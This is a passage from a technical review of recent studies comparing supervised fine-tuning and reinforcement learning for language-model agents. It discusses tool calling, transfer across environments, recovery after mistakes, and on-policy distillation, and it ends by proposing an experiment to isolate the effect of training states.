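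Both studies took their best SFT data largely or entirely from models that had already gone through RL. They show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT on ordinary expert traces would do as well. They also provide little evidence about drift, because Hou and colleagues trained their student models on single answers, which have no earlier turns that could go wrong.

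### Tool calls and new environments

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) made the most systematic comparison for tool calling in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on each of three datasets of tool calls and on a mixture. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings. In the 54 settings they count as transfer, GRPO was best in 29 and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was under one point. SFT followed by GRPO was rarely best in either group.

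In 18 of those 54 settings, the model had trained on the mixture, which contains examples from all three datasets. Across the other 36, GRPO is best in 25, ties with SFT in one, and leads SFT by 1.4 points on average. The difference varies widely between settings. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Glaive dataset scored 72.8% on xLAM after GRPO and 43.5% after SFT. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained on ToolACE scored 41.4% on xLAM after GRPO and 75.5% after SFT.

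None of this bears much on drift, because Laskar and colleagues score single calls. In both kinds of training and in the test, any conversation before the call comes from the dataset, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Since the states are essentially the same, the comparison is about the signal, the failures and the distance. There is some evidence that distance matters. At 4 billion parameters, SFT scored 88.0% on xLAM with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, and 80.4% when it changed all the weights.

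In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used tasks that take many turns, so drift can occur. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models by RL in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. Scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one in the training environment, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others. Training in BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at each turn.

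One of Xi and colleagues' agents, trained on household chores, issued almost the same search again and again when it had to answer questions. Such looping is a typical symptom of drift in SFT students, but this agent had trained entirely on its own runs. Those runs were in a different environment, so they had not prepared it for the states it reached when answering questions. Xi and colleagues didn't train SFT students for comparison, and SFT might have transferred even less well.

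### After a planted mistake

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* addresses the question more directly by comparing single decisions before and after RL. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on several tasks, two of which let them score individual actions. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and a program can calculate exactly how good each move is, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits code, sees the unit test results and revises the code. The score is the share of tests the code passes.

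The researchers took half their states from runs by the model before RL and half from runs by the model after RL. In each state, they sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average scores. They then repeated the comparison in states just after a mistake. The mistake in FrozenLake was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model edit the program so that it passed fewer tests.

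| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL model chose better actions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after a mistake where the RL model chose better actions | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from states after a mistake, before RL | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from states after a mistake, after RL | 38.5% | 51.3% |

RL made the model no better at ordinary decisions, and slightly worse on average, but clearly better at decisions after a mistake. RL's advantage also appeared mainly in the later turns of a run. This fits the drift view well, because a model that trains on its own runs often has to act after a mistake.

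But the comparison is with the model before RL, which had not trained on expert traces for these tasks, so its weakness after mistakes can't come from the narrowness of such traces. It could come from pretraining, for example if the model tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes, as an error-prone author would. To show that RL repairs a weakness of SFT, the researchers would have to run the same test on a model trained with SFT on expert traces.

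The success rates in the table also don't establish that the RL model's advantage is specific to states after a mistake. The RL model finished more tasks from ordinary starts too, and the researchers don't report success rates from the middle of error-free runs. Only the scores for single actions show a difference between ordinary states and states after a mistake.

The planted mistakes weren't the agents' own, either. The study's small test on failed tool calls is better in this respect because its errors came from the models' own runs, about half from each model. RL raised the correction rate in that test too.

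The number of turns allowed suggests another reason for the pattern. An agent that can submit ten programs loses nothing if the first is rough, so RL may teach it to try early and repair later. This would explain why RL helped much less when turns were scarce. The researchers also tried varying the turn limit during RL. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

| Task and turn limit | Before RL | RL, fixed limit | RL, varied limit |
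|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a quarter of the turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, all turns | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, a quarter of the turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, all turns | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

With a varied limit, RL improved ordinary decisions as well as recovery. Both versions of RL used the model's own states and the same reward for success, so what the model learned in those states depended heavily on how much a mistake reduced its expected reward. In FrozenLake, an RL method that assigns credit to individual steps also improved the model's actions in ordinary states.

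### SFT and RL from the same state

*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) includes the comparison with SFT that the previous study lacks. Liu and Qian ran a pair of released 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with SFT and one with RL, four times on each of 30 household tasks in ALFWorld. Whenever a run reached a state exactly two actions from success, they copied the state with its full history and gave each model two actions to finish the task from there. They tested the models both in rooms that had appeared in training and in new ones.

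| Rooms | Model that reached the state | Runs that got there | SFT model finishes | RL model finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | SFT | 13.3% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| New | RL | 82.5% | 58.6% | 96.0% |
| From training | SFT | 15.8% | 31.6% | 57.9% |
| From training | RL | 81.7% | 53.1% | 79.6% |

Most of RL's lead came from getting within two actions of success more often. In new rooms, the SFT model succeeded in 5.8% of runs on its own and the RL model in 79.2%. When the RL model started and the SFT model finished, 48.3% of runs succeeded, compared with 12.5% when the SFT model started and the RL model finished. Better early play therefore accounts for between 42.5 and 66.7 points of the 73.4-point gap, depending on which model finishes. In almost all the SFT runs that never got close, the model looped through actions that changed nothing, and giving it more turns did not help. Either drift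 or not knowing how to do the task would produce such loops.

The last two actions are a cleaner test, and the results suggest that drift is not the whole explanation. If the SFT model failed mainly because of the history it had written, it should have finished well from states the RL model had reached. In new rooms, it finished the task from 58.6% of those states, while the RL model finished 96.0%. In one case, the SFT model was already holding the pencil it had to put on a shelf, but it used one of its two actions to look around. The RL model's history may also have been unfamiliar to the SFT model, but the RL model easily handled histories written by the SFT model.

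The SFT model did worse in states it had reached itself, by 14.8 points in new rooms and 21.5 in rooms from training. Some of that is probably because those states were harder. The RL model, tested in the same states, did worse in them by 2.2 and 21.7 points, respectively. Subtracting its losses leaves a loss of 12.6 points specific to the SFT model in new rooms and none in rooms from training. But neither figure is reliable, because the SFT model reached only 16 such states in new rooms and 19 in rooms from training. The RL model also did so well in new rooms that its score could barely reflect whether the states were harder.

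Liu and Qian ran a similar test on travel planning, in which one model wrote the final plan from another's research. At 1.5 billion parameters, the SFT model produced a correct plan in 7.8% of cases when given the RL model's research, compared with 6.1% from its own. The RL model reached 33.9% from the same research. At 7 billion parameters, the RL model's research helped the SFT model much more, raising its success rate from 20.0% to 38.9%. Small SFT models may therefore be limited more by what they can do in a good state than by the states they reach, with the reverse true of larger ones.

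These experiments show which part of a run RL improved, but not what about RL training caused the improvement. The RL models presumably started from the SFT models, so they also had more training, a different training signal and practice on failed runs.

### The same states with different signals

Reinforcement learning barely helped in the software-repair experiments of Li and colleagues, even though it trains on the agent's own states. If training on those states were enough to improve an agent, it should help almost everywhere. Li and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified.

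| Training | States | Signal | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | student's | pass or fail | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| On-policy distillation | student's | expert's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| SFT | expert's | expert's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |

RL gained about two tasks out of 466 for each student. Distillation, which trained on the student's own runs with the expert's probabilities as the signal, gained 12.2 and 18.5 points. The choice of states made much less difference than the choice of signal, since SFT on the expert's states came within 0.5 and 2.8 points of distillation. Even that gap can't be attributed to the states alone, because distillation and SFT use different losses.

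The comparison is unfair to RL in one respect, because RL used only 293 tasks, chosen to be moderately difficult, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Li and colleagues' students also began with very low success rates, so many groups of attempts probably contained no success to learn from. But RL can work even when a model starts out weak. In ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.2% to 91.8% by RL alone. ALFWorld's household chores offer fewer possible actions than a codebase, so a weak model is more likely to find a good one by chance.

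RL thus gained less than one point in one setting and nearly 79 in another, although the student trained on its own states in both. Training on those states may be necessary for the large gain, but it isn't sufficient. Li and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion, since the same kind of student improved when it had a better signal, in the form of expert answers in states it had helped to reach.

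### A comparison that changes only the states

Some SFT experiments vary the states in the training data without switching to RL. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their satellite-image agents on error-free traces, the agents' tool calls matched the reference calls better, but the share of interactions with errors rose to 57.4% and 57.8% at the two model sizes. Training on a teacher's traces that included recoveries lowered that share. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) added altered traces to SFT, which reduced the accuracy loss from 45.3% to 5.3% when a tool redirected the agent. SFT can therefore teach an agent to respond to problems if its training data include some. But the problems in these experiments came from the teacher's mistakes or from deliberately introduced changes, and a student's own mistakes may look different.

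The effect of training on the student's own states is harder to isolate within RL. Even if a run starts in an expert's state, the student's own actions soon determine the states that follow, so researchers would need to train on one action at a time. They could train a student on expert traces, keep a frozen copy of it, and collect states from the expert's runs and the student's runs on the same tasks. In each state, the student would propose eight actions. The frozen copy would finish the run after each one, and the tests would provide the reward. Two students would then train with the same algorithm, one on states from the expert's runs and the other on states from the student's runs.

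The two sets of states should match in turn number and in how often the frozen copy succeeds from them. Otherwise, the student's states would probably be harder, and more of its groups would contain only failures. A penalty on KL divergence could keep both students equally far from their starting model. Both students would then have the same training signal, treatment of failures and distance from that model.

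If the student trained on its own states did much better than the other on whole tasks, especially after mistakes, training on those states would explain much of RL's advantage. If both improved equally, the reward or the penalty for failure would better explain it. Comparing them with a third student, trained by SFT on the expert's actions in the student's states, would show how much the training signal adds. If the students solve about a quarter of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference requires about 1,800 independent test runs per student, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.
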